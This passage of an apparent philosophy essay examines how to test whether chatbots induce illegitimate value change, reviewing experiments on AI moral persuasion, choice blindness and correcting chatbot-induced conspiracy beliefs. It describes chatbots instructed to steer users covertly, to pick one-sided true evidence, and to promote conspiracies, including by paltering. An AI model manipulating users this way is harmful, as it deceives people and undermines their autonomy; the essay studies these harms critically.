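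In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with two chatbots built on GPT-4o. They instructed one to reason as a deontologist, for whom some acts are wrong even if they do more good than harm, and the other as a utilitarian, for whom the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each participant discussed every dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, before judging that dilemma again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more. The analysis included 124 of the 160 people recruited.

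The dilemmas came in two kinds so that the researchers could score the two ways of thinking separately. In ten of them, a harmful act would bring about a better result overall, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten, the act does more harm than good, so both theories reject it. Let $P_1$ be the share of the first kind in which a person rejects the act, and $P_2$ the share of the second. The standard formulas for her utilitarian score $U$ and her deontological score $D$ are

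$$U = P_2 - P_1, \qquad D = \frac{P_1}{1 - U}$$

Someone who rejects the act in 4 of the first ten dilemmas and 9 of the second ten gets $U = 0.5$ and $D = 0.8$. She pays attention to results but is also reluctant to do harm.

The table shows the average scores, which appear to be on a standardised scale where 1 is roughly the typical difference between people.

| Score | Chatbot | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
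|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The groups began with almost equal scores. Right after the conversations, they differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological score and 0.98 in utilitarian score, both large effects. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The deontological difference had shrunk by about 40%, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight. They also suggest that utilitarian influence lasts longer, because only the deontological group's decline was statistically significant. But the two declines were 0.23 and 0.16 points, and finding only one of them significant doesn't show that they differ.

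Lyu and colleagues take the persistence as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But some people may have remembered their earlier decisions, because the final questionnaire used the same dilemmas they had discussed one by one with the chatbot. New dilemmas would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, the deontological chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered utilitarian scores by 0.75. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 and had no clear effect on deontological ones. So both chatbots changed people's judgments, which the first experiment couldn't show just by comparing the two chatbot groups with each other.

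Participants in the second experiment also rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including mandatory vaccination and freedom to choose abortion. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rise in deontological scores lowered agreement with ten of them, by up to about half a point on a seven-point scale. The rise in utilitarian scores had no detectable effect. These findings are less secure than the main ones because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random but not the scores, so the estimates assume that nothing else links a person's deontological score to her opinion of the policies.

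People don't always follow whichever side they hear. In a dissertation by Wolff, participants received written advice on nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone for a greater good. Deontological advice reliably led to more deontological choices, but utilitarian advice had little effect. This uneven result suggests that people brought something of their own to the decision. Lyu and colleagues' participants followed both sides, perhaps because their conversations were long, with about 50 exchanges per person in the first experiment.

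### When the first answer sets the direction

Lyu and colleagues assigned the direction of influence at random. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong based the direction on each participant's first answer, which makes their results harder to interpret.

Fifty-three young adults rated how immoral eight short scenarios were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scenario again. In four rounds, a persuasive chatbot discussed the scenario, and in the other four, a neutral chatbot chatted about topics such as whether cats are better than dogs. Forty-seven of them rated all the scenarios again about two weeks later.

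The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. The direction was random only when the rating was exactly 5. Ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and were 6.81 two weeks later. Twenty-six people had also given ratings that it tried to raise, and these rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and were 4.67 two weeks later.

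Some of this movement could have happened without persuasion. Suppose a woman's settled view of the manager is about 7, but her answers vary between 6 and 8. If she answers 8 today, her next answer will probably be lower. People who give extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones next time, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. The chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, so regression and persuasion would move the ratings in the same direction.

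The researchers checked for this by splitting the control scenarios into those people first rated above 5 and those they rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five-minute conversation, while the ratings the chatbot targeted did, which is fairly good evidence of an immediate effect. By the follow-up two weeks later, however, the high control ratings had also fallen significantly ($p = 0.005$), as expected from regression to the mean. The difference between them and the persuaded ratings therefore shrank, because the persuaded ratings held steady over the same period, as the researchers emphasise. Some of the drop that remained at two weeks would probably have happened without the chatbot.

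Regression to the mean alone could also make the persuasive chatbot look more effective than the neutral one on one of their main measures. For the persuasive chatbot, they counted movement in the direction it pushed as positive, so regression raised the score whether the first rating was high or low. For the neutral chatbot, they counted only upward movement as positive, so regression from high and low ratings partly cancelled out.

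The paper also claims that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. The standardised effect sizes did increase, but in the full sample the ratings at the follow-up did not differ significantly from those right after the conversation for either the stricter push ($p > 0.999$) or the lenient one ($p = 0.691$). A constant effect fits the data at least as well as a growing one.

Another weakness is that the neutral chatbot never discussed the scenarios. Thinking for five minutes about why a manager might promote a relative could soften anyone's judgement, even without persuasion. Choosing the direction at random would have dealt with both this problem and regression to the mean, because people pushed toward leniency and people pushed toward strictness would have started with similar ratings. The persuasive chatbot probably did change people's judgements at the time, especially in the stricter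 direction, where the shift was more than a point. It is much less certain how much of that change remained after two weeks.

### People's own accounts of what moved them

People may not be able to say what changed their minds, because they may not have noticed the influence. The Hong Kong researchers used the similar likability and convincingness ratings mentioned earlier to judge whether participants had noticed it. But people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person. A better check would be to ask participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their view, and in which direction.

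Asking people directly why their preferences changed has limits too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an onlooker would.

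Later researchers thought this went too far. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right and kept preferring the newest pair as long as it seemed no worse. If so, position affected the choice only indirectly, and the shoppers were right to deny that it was their reason. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had argued in 1980 that people can report their current and very recent thoughts fairly accurately but are less reliable about causes. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues found in 2013 that careful interviewing helps. They secretly replaced the photograph a person had chosen with a different one, a trick that most people in an earlier experiment had missed. When an interviewer first helped people recall how they had made the choice, 80% noticed the swap.

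These replies give reason to trust some kinds of self-report, but self-report is less reliable when values have changed gradually over several months. The evaluator is then asking about causes, and about moments that the person has mostly forgotten. If Ruth says that the chatbot caused her new ambitions, or that it had nothing to do with them, her answer is weak evidence either way. A diary from the time or the saved conversations would be more useful.

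This also makes unawareness of an influence a poor marker of induced drift. People fail to notice many influences that nobody objects to, and Daniel may never realise how much his friend's enthusiasm mattered. Awareness doesn't always protect people. The Hong Kong researchers cite an experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias.

An evaluator can often establish deliberate concealment without relying on anyone's memory. The Hong Kong chatbot, for example, had instructions never to reveal which way it was steering the conversation. Those instructions are evidence of how the influencer operated, regardless of what the participants noticed.

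### Good teachers also cause change

A university could assign students at random to an ethics seminar and find that, by the end of term, they care more about distant strangers than the students who didn't get a place. The seminar would have caused the change, and its students might have moved further from the baseline than any chatbot user. A swap test might produce the same pattern as the experiment with two chatbots, with students of a Kantian professor becoming more Kantian and students of a utilitarian more utilitarian. Few people would conclude that the university had manipulated the students.

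Wolff found that advice from people and from AI influenced moral choices to a similar extent, so we can't conclude from a large effect alone that an AI system did something a human adviser wouldn't.

Evidence about causes can rule out an influencer, since a chatbot that made no difference to Ruth's values can't have corrupted them. But it can't show that an influencer's effect was corrupting, because the seminar and the cult both changed people's values. To tell these two cases apart, an evaluator can start by asking whether the students would have resisted a bad argument.

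## Testing whether the change responds to reasons

Suppose the professor who taught the ethics seminar had argued badly. If her students would still have come to care more about distant strangers, her arguments didn't change them, and the evaluator should look for another cause, such as her charm or their wish for a good grade. If bad arguments would not have changed the students, their new values depend at least partly on how good her reasons were. Philosophers call this dependence *reasons-responsiveness*, and John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known account of it in *Responsibility and Control* (1998).

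### Fischer and Ravizza's account

Fischer and Ravizza try to explain when people are morally responsible for their actions. They look at the process that actually led to an action, such as deliberation, habit or compulsion, which they call the *mechanism*. They keep that mechanism fixed, imagine that the person had different reasons, and ask what she would have done.

First, the mechanism must let her recognise reasons, in a pattern that makes sense and includes some moral reasons. A woman who would skip a concert if the ticket cost $100, but not if it cost $200, isn't taking the price into account. Second, the mechanism must let her react to the reasons she recognises. Fischer and Ravizza require much less here. She only has to act differently in at least one possible situation because she had good reason to. A gambler who sees that he should stop but carries on can still be to blame. In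 their view, if he can respond to one such reason, he has the capacity to respond to others.

Third, the mechanism must be her own. She makes it hers by taking responsibility for it, which means seeing that her choices have effects and accepting that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. Most people do this gradually as they grow up. If a scientist secretly implanted a device that made her decisions, the mechanism wouldn't be hers, however well it responded to reasons.

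This account works less well for changes of value. Elsa would presumably leave a cult meeting if the building caught fire, so her mechanism responds to at least one reason. That may be enough to make her responsible for recruiting her cousin, but it hardly shows that the cult changed her values acceptably, since a person can be responsible for acting on values that someone else induced in her. An evaluator therefore needs a stricter standard: the value itself must respond to the reasons for and against it across a fair range of cases.

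The ownership condition is also easier to meet than it looks. Elsa may sincerely take responsibility for her new way of thinking. Fischer and Ravizza add that a person's view of herself must rest on appropriate evidence. This requirement might exclude Elsa if the cult hid the drugs from her, but probably not if it told her about them.

It is also hard for the evaluator to decide which process to keep fixed. A single action usually has one main mechanism, but a value may form over months through argument, imitation, habit and mood. In Daniel's case, two descriptions of the process may both be partly true. If it was "listening to music with a friend", it could easily have ended in boredom. If it was "trying to please a friend", it might have ended in a love of jazz no matter what the band played.

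### Varying the reasons

To turn the account into a test, an evaluator can keep the source fixed and vary the quality of its reasons:

1. Measure how much a group of people care about something, such as the welfare of strangers.
2. Assign them at random to hear the same source recommend the same view with sound reasons, with flawed reasons or with none.
3. Measure again and compare how far each group has moved.

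If sound reasons move people further than flawed ones or none, the extra movement is a response to the reasons. If all three versions move people equally, something else about the source or its recommendation is causing the change. A swap test instead changes the side that the influencer takes.

The flaws have to be ones people could notice but might miss, such as a statistic that doesn't support the conclusion. An influencer who wants to succeed won't offer obvious nonsense, so resisting it is a weak test.

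Testing one person is harder because she can hear an argument for the first time only once. If Ruth says that a particular argument made her more ambitious, the evaluator can check its main premise and tell her if it is false. If her ambition then doesn't weaken at all, it probably didn't depend much on that argument, though she may have found other reasons for it since.

Many changes of value don't come from arguments, so there are no premises to check. Daniel, for example, came to love jazz by listening to it. We can still ask what would have happened if the experience had been different. Several weeks of dull, badly played jazz would probably have left him bored, so his new preference responded to something in the music. By contrast, the cult's drugs and psychological techniques might have made Elsa love any music the cult chose.

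This extension doesn't cover every case. New parents often come to care less about their careers and more about their child, and most of them would have loved almost any child they had, whatever the child's merits. Few people would call the change illegitimate for that reason. Failure to respond to reasons is better evidence of induced drift when the person thinks her new value rests on reasons, as Ruth does.

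### Conviction and deference

People can adopt a view because they see the reasons for it or because they trust whoever recommends it. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai illustrate the difference with Sonja and Rahij, who are deciding whether to go for a walk. If Rahij says that it is raining and Sonja takes his word for it, that is *deference*. If he points at the window and she looks, she sees the rain for herself, which can be called *conviction*.

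Learning that a source is unreliable undermines only the reasons that depend on trusting it. If Sonja learns that Rahij likes to joke about the weather, she loses her reason to believe what he told her, but she still has the evidence of what she saw through the window. Both kinds of reason can also apply at once, as when a friend's advice counts partly because of her arguments and partly because she is usually right.

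Deference is often reasonable. Nobody alive can observe who the last Byzantine emperor was, and few people would study physics for years just to confirm why the sky is blue. Many moral judgments also depend on facts that most of us have to learn from others, such as whether fish feel pain. Deferring on the moral question itself may also be reasonable. A man quarrelling with his sister over an inheritance may judge the dispute less well than a fair-minded friend would, and if he knows this, it seems sensible for him to give the friend's opinion extra weight.

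Several philosophers object to deference on moral questions in particular. Alison Hills argues that people can learn *that* something is wrong by taking someone's word for it, but have to work out *why* for themselves. A woman who knows only that she shouldn't steal from a friend has little basis for judging a new kind of case, such as whether to use the friend's password without asking. Iskra Fileva argues that people owe it to their community to use their own judgement, since otherwise nobody would catch the mistakes of priests, parents and philosophers. Robert Howell adds that a person who only follows advice may act well without developing a good character.

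These objections give people reasons to want more than deference, but they don't make every deferential change a case of induced drift. A child who takes her grandmother's word that cruelty is wrong hasn't been manipulated. The more important question is whether her trust would weaken if her grandmother proved unreliable. An influencer who fakes expertise to win trust, or who hides past mistakes, interferes with people's ability to adjust their trust in this way.

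Based on Hills's argument, an evaluator can also test whether the person can apply the view to a new case and say where it stops applying. Someone who understands why the view is right should be able to do this, while someone who has only deferred will more often have to go back and ask the person they deferred to.

### Experiments with moral advice

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested which of the two happens when people take moral advice from a chatbot. In one of their everyday dilemmas, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. Participants marked what he should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option (−50) to the altruistic one (+50).

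In the first study, 189 people in the UK read advice on six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference to their answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

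In the second study, 490 people first asked their own questions of a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. The useless version, for example, told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance. On a scale from −50 to +50, people rated the helpful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33. Everyone then read competent advice on one dilemma, which they believed the same chatbot had written. The advice was either selfish or altruistic. The two kinds of advice moved people apart by about 24 points among those who had used the helpful version and about 29 points among those who had used the useless one. The difference between those two gaps is small enough to be chance.

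If people had deferred to the chatbot because of its record, the useless version should have persuaded them less. They might have been weighing the reasons in the final advice, which is sensible even when the source is poor. Or they might have accepted any recommendation that looked competent.

The third study, with 663 people, was designed to separate these possibilities. The chatbot was always helpful beforehand and always recommended the selfish option, but it supported the recommendation in one of three ways:

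- *Good reasons*: the competent advice from the earlier studies.
- *No reasons*: a bare recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make up the length.
- *Absurd reasons*: for example, that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

People given no reasons moved about 7 points toward the selfish option. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from the selfish option, but the researchers hadn't predicted this result and advise interpreting it cautiously. They conclude that people follow a chatbot's recommendation as long as it seems good enough, and stop when something is obviously wrong with it. Krügel and colleagues independently found that adding a justification to ChatGPT's advice on a dilemma about sacrificing someone didn't make the advice more persuasive.

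The evidence for deference is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Landes and colleagues report an average movement of 8.4 points for the first two groups together, so people who got good reasons must have moved by about 10. The estimated benefit of good reasons is therefore about 3 points, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way based on the reported statistics. Good reasons might have added nothing or doubled the effect.

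The group that got no reasons also knew the main argument for selling the laptop online, because the restated dilemma told them that it could sell for $300 instead of $200. A recommendation may have prompted some people to think again about a consideration they already had, which is closer to conviction than to deference. A harder dilemma, with reasons that people were unlikely to think of themselves, would be a better test. So would plausible but flawed reasons, since people who read about sentient laptops may simply have concluded that the chatbot was broken.

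The participants' own reports didn't match their behaviour very well. Those who got good reasons were more likely than those who got none to say the reasons had made them rethink their answer, even though their answers hadn't clearly moved further. People in all three groups were about equally likely to say they would have given the same answer whatever the chatbot advised.

### Defending views one never expressed

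Asking people to explain their new values may not be an adequate substitute for experiments. Even if Ruth gives a thoughtful account of why achievement matters, reasons may not have led her to value it. Research on *choice blindness* gives grounds for this doubt. Researchers use the photograph-switching trick mentioned earlier, or secretly alter a person's survey answers, and then ask her to explain the choice or answer attributed to her.

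In the original experiment, people objected to only 13% of the switched photographs. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered voters' answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign so that the answers seemed to support the opposing camp. Voters detected no more than 22% of the alterations.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether people's political attitudes change after they are misled about their own earlier answers. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants recruited in Sweden, people used a tablet to rate, from 0 to 100, their agreement with 12 political proposals, such as returning schools from local to national control. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person. The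 tablet had moved two of these across the middle of the scale, so that agreement became disagreement or the reverse. Half the participants only read out and confirmed their positions, while the other half also explained them. Everyone could correct an answer at any time.

People accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. They then rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. The table shows how far their ratings moved from the original answers toward the altered ones, using estimates from both experiments combined.

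| Response to the altered answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected it, not asked to explain | 3 points | 2 points |
| Corrected it, asked to explain | 4 points | 2 points |
| Accepted it, not asked to explain | 20 points | 11 points |
| Accepted it, asked to explain | 30 points | 20 points |

A week later, 41% to 47% of the ratings for altered answers that participants had accepted were on the opposite side of the scale from where they started, compared with 12% to 17% for unaltered answers.

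The table exaggerates the effect somewhat, because people chose whether to accept an answer, and those who accepted were already less confident. The tablet randomly selected which answers to alter, so comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer. In that comparison, altering an answer moved later ratings by 12 or 13 points within minutes and by about 5 to 7 points after a week.

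Strandberg and colleagues also conclude that people persuade themselves further by giving reasons, which is plausible but less well supported. Participants who had to explain their answers corrected more of the altered ones, so those who still accepted an altered answer may have held especially weak views. When all the altered answers are included, explaining added only about 3 points to the change in views in each experiment, and neither result was statistically significant. Among participants who accepted an altered answer, those who talked for longer didn't change their views more.

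Later work disputes how blind people are to these switches. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 64 people, who chose between pairs of photographs or faces. Participants objected to a little over half of the switches. When the researchers revealed the trick and asked which pairs had been switched, participants correctly identified 65.5% of the switches they had not objected to. Their pupils had also widened during those trials, a sign of surprise. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others took the switches to be part of the experiment. Some of the later answers may be lucky guesses, especially for the faces, which people remembered poorly.

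If this explanation carries over to political views, people know their own views better than the earlier studies implied. But that wouldn't make their stated reasons more trustworthy. Of the ten participants in the photograph experiment who never objected to a switch, eight said afterwards that they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen, even though they suspected or knew it wasn't the one they had chosen.

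The quality of an explanation doesn't reveal much either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written answers and then showed them the rejected one as their choice. They missed 91% of the switches, and their explanations for the switched answers were as long as those for their real choices and took as long to write. One participant who had chosen an answer linking the name "morning star" to the planet Venus then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

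So if Ruth can give good reasons for her ambition, we learn only that she can think of some, not that they produced it or that she would give it up if they failed. We learn more by changing the reasons and seeing whether the value changes. Confidence may also help. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found in Argentina that people were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't detected the change. Unlike the Swedish researchers, they found no shift in voting intentions, so these effects probably depend on the setting.

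An evaluator should measure a person's values before asking her to justify them, because explaining a view may strengthen it.

### True reasons chosen by someone else

A person can respond to reasons perfectly well and still be misled, if somebody else decides which reasons she gets. Suppose Ruth gives a lot of weight to helping strangers, but would give it less if she thought that most strangers exploit generous people. She has no opinion on that claim, so her odds are even, and she asks a chatbot. It has access to 100 true and independent reports. Fifty of them each double the odds that the claim is true, and the other fifty each halve them. Taken together, they cancel out:

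$$2^{50} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{50} = 1$$

The chatbot shows her ten reports, all from the first fifty. If she takes them to be a fair sample, her odds become

$$1 \times 2^{10} = 1{,}024 \text{ to } 1$$

She is now 99.9% sure that strangers exploit generous people, and she starts to care less about helping strangers. If ten reports were chosen at random, all ten would come from that side only about once in 1,700 tries.

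Ruth would pass the test described above. If the chatbot had shown her only five reports, her odds would have been 32 to 1. If it had shown her five from each side, they would have stayed even. If she had learned that one of the ten was false, she would have halved her odds to 512 to 1. She wasn't deferring to the chatbot's opinion, because it needn't have given one. Her only mistake was trusting that the reports were a fair sample.

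Now suppose she knows that the chatbot picks only reports that support the claim. Her odds should then depend on how likely she was to see ten such reports if the claim is true, compared with how likely she was to see them if it is false. Say that each report has a two-thirds chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a one-third chance if it is false, which is why one supporting report normally doubles the odds. Even if the claim is false, about 33 of the 100 reports should support it, so the chatbot could almost certainly have found ten. Both probabilities are therefore close to 1, so the ten reports give her almost no evidence either way, and her odds should go back to even.

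If she also knew that the chatbot had shown her every supporting report among the 100, the same ten would be overwhelming evidence against the claim, because the other 90 must all oppose it.

She doesn't have to be certain about the selection. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot picks only supporting reports, and that otherwise it picks at random. Her odds should then be

$$\frac{0.9 \times (2/3)^{10} + 0.1}{0.9 \times (1/3)^{10} + 0.1} \approx 1.16 \text{ to } 1$$

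Even a 1% chance that the chatbot selected the reports brings the odds down from 1,024 to about 2.7. A random sample would rarely contain ten supporting reports out of ten, but a selected one almost certainly would, so that result should make her suspicious of the chatbot.

One-sided advice can be sound. A doctor may give only the reasons for an operation because she has weighed all the evidence and thinks it clearly favours operating. Her advice is worth following if she would have argued against the operation had the evidence pointed the other way. An evaluator can likewise ask whether the chatbot would have shown Ruth different reports if most of the 100 had opposed the claim. Even careful tests of Ruth's own reasoning can't show this, so the evaluator has to check the chatbot's instructions or compare what it shows people with what it leaves out.

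## Testing whether the change can be undone

Suppose a friend finds the 90 reports that the chatbot left out and shows them to Ruth. Her odds go back to even, and she soon cares about helping strangers as much as she did before. The friend is relieved that Ruth could still change her mind and that the chatbot did no lasting harm. An evaluator who sees the same reversal might be more troubled, because a change undone so easily was probably not well founded.

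One source of confusion is that "reversible" can refer to three different tests.

| Test | When it applies | How to run it | What is supposed to count as legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | While the change is under way | Find out what stopping would have cost and how many people in the same position stopped | The person could have stopped or turned back |
| Fading | After the influence has ended | Measure again weeks or months later, alongside a comparison group | Disputed: some take a lasting change as a sign of learning, others as a sign of damage |
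| Correction | After the change | Rebut false claims or reveal a hidden influence, then measure again | Disputed: surviving correction may show good reasons or a closed mind |

### Leaving while the change is under way

To run the exit test, an evaluator can check whether someone who tried to leave would have lost money, friends or a place to live, and whether anyone would have stopped her. The evaluator can also count how many people left. The sociologist Eileen Barker did this in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), her study of the Unification Church, when many parents and journalists believed that the church brainwashed young people at residential workshops. She found that about nine in ten people who attended the workshops didn't join, and that most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years.

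This is good evidence that the workshops couldn't convert just anyone, but much weaker evidence about the few who stayed. They may have found a life they wanted, or the church may have worn down their ability to leave. If a group's methods trapped one recruit in twenty and had no effect on the others, the group's exit record would still look excellent, because nineteen would leave without difficulty. To judge Elsa's case, an evaluator needs to know what happened to people who were as isolated as she was and had been in the cult as long.

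Barker's recruits also had earlier lives to return to, whereas a woman who grew up in such a group may be free to leave but know nobody outside it. And people can keep a group's values after leaving, so a high exit rate doesn't show that former members returned to their earlier values.

Some people deliberately give up the ability to back out. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering toward them. Like the woman on the hanging bridge, he deserves credit for the choice he made beforehand.

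### Fading and the fox's grapes

The best-known argument for treating fading as a bad sign comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are too sour to eat. Elster calls preferences like this *adaptive*, because they adjust to what a person can get. He raises them as a problem for utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that view, nobody loses anything if the fox goes without grapes, since he doesn't want them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

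Elster separates adaptive preferences from learning partly by whether they reverse. A preference that someone formed because an option was unavailable should go away when the option becomes available, but a preference based on something they learned should remain. We could test the fox by putting a ladder against the vine. If he climbs up and eats, his dislike depended on the grapes being out of reach. If he once tasted grapes from that vine and found them sour, he will probably leave them alone.

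If a preference disappears when the options return, that is evidence against learning, but if it stays, it could be either learning or habit. Mongin (1991) notes that Elster counts both habit and learning as changes that don't reverse, and that the two look alike from outside. Elster's example is a farmer who has worked in the city and goes back to the countryside full of nostalgia. He may have tried both lives and made an informed choice, or he may just be hooked on the life he was used to. Similarly, Elsa might go on venerating jazz for years after leaving the cult simply because she had done it every day.

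The test can also mislead if the evaluator changes too much at once. Elster describes a man who wants to go to Paris whenever he is in London and to London whenever he is in Paris. Mongin points out that this man's options never change, because he can leave either city when he likes; only his location does. So an evaluator who wants to know whether a missing option shaped a preference should restore that option and leave everything else alone. If Elsa's family takes her away from the cult, its drugs, her friends and her daily routine at the same time, and her love of jazz then fades, they won't know which of these had kept it going.

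Even a clean reversal doesn't prove that the change was illegitimate. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), distinguishes several responses to not getting what we want. The fox in the fable falsely comes to believe that the grapes are sour. Other people see that an unattainable wish is making them miserable and stop wishing for it, as the Stoics and Epicureans recommended. Breakey argues that this second response is reasonable, and often autonomous even when the person doesn't plan it carefully. For example, a pianist who injures her hand might gradually stop wanting to perform, then want to again years later when an operation restores the hand. Her wish returned with the option, just as the fox's would, but she never deceived herself about the music or her hand, so nothing seems wrong with how she gave it up.

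Breakey also suggests that in many of Elster's cases the original desire never went away. People who can't have something scorn it and dwell on its faults, but when it becomes available they stop and admit that they wanted it all along. If this is right, a swift reversal sometimes shows that a person's preferences hadn't really changed, rather than that they had changed in a bad way.

### Whether Elster and Ammann disagree

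Elster treats a return to the old preference as a sign that nothing was learned, while Ammann counts the ability to turn back in favour of legitimacy. These views conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different stages. Ammann asks what a person could have done while the change was happening, and Elster asks what happens to the new preference once the conditions that produced it are gone.

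Daniel does well on both counts. He was free to stop, and his love of jazz would probably survive his friend's moving abroad. The fox does badly on both, since he didn't direct the change and it would vanish if he had a ladder. Finley's results could be mixed. Finley was also free to stop, but if their obsession died within a month of the app switching to cooking videos, Elster's test would suggest that they hadn't discovered much in jazz. A person can be free to stop and still pick up a passing craze, so an evaluator who wrote down only "reversible: yes" would be combining two findings that point in opposite directions.

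If Ammann's criterion required people to be able to undo a finished change whenever they chose, learning would usually fail it. Someone who has found out how a slaughterhouse works can't decide to stop knowing it, and may not be able to go back to enjoying meat. It makes more sense to ask whether she could correct her new value if she came across good reasons to.

### Correcting beliefs that a chatbot induced

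In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They then exchanged up to ten messages with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again. The analysis included only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75.

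The experiments differed in how the researchers set up the chatbot. In one they used a version with its safeguards removed, in another the standard version, and in another the standard version instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

| Chatbot | Participants | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
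| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, accurate arguments only | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the chatbot was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them. In those two experiments, people also rated the chatbot that promoted the theories as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger.

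Everyone who had talked to a chatbot promoting the theory then learned that it had misled them. They answered questions to confirm they understood this, and talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 17.7 points among those who had talked to the version without safeguards and by 14.6 among those who had talked to the standard one. Both groups ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

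Costello and colleagues conclude that the induced beliefs were reversible, and they clearly were in the sense that they yielded to correction. But belief fell below its starting point, which suggests that the correction did more than remove false claims. The second chatbot argued against the theory, and such conversations lower belief by about 12 points even in people who haven't been misled. Some participants may also have given the answer they now knew the researchers considered right. To separate these effects, researchers could tell some of the misled participants only that the chatbot had been deceptive, and give them no arguments against the theory.

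The researchers corrected participants straight after misleading them, as they surely had to, so the experiments can't show what would have happened if people had held the false beliefs for a month. The beliefs might have faded on their own, or people might have repeated them to friends and found more support for them, which would have made them harder to correct.

The success of the correction doesn't show that the original change was induced drift, because these experiments didn't test whether a misleading chatbot could undo a well-founded change just as quickly. The similar rises and falls in the table suggest that it might. A belief may give way under argument because it was weak or because the person arguing was skilled. The result is informative only if the correction is accurate, which the evaluator has to check separately.

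### When there is nothing false to correct

The instruction to be accurate weakened the promoting chatbot in two ways. First, it failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Costello and colleagues read 60 of them and found that the chatbot often began by supporting the theory, then turned against it as it brought in accurate information. Second, when the chatbot did argue for the theory, its effect was 67% smaller than the standard chatbot's.

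But the chatbot still raised belief when instructed to be accurate, and it did so mostly with true statements. The researchers had another AI system rate the accuracy of the claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Under the accuracy instruction, claims for and against the theories scored 90 and 91. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting a theory raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments. The researchers think the chatbot was *paltering*, or misleading people with true statements, for example by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

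Rebutting false claims won't undo this kind of influence, because it may involve hardly any. Ruth's ten reports were all true, and she changed her mind back because she saw the reports that the chatbot had withheld. A correction test therefore has to supply missing information as well as remove false information, and the evaluator needs a way to find out what is missing.

### Telling people about the influence

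An evaluator can also tell the person how a change came about without arguing against the new view. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, gives a reason to expect this to undo the change in cases like the fox's. He argues that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because they involve covert influence, meaning that they have an explanation the person must be unaware of. The fox can hardly go on thinking the grapes are sour if he accepts that he thinks so only because he can't reach them. By contrast, someone who deliberately trains herself to want what she can afford changes her tastes while knowing why they are changing.

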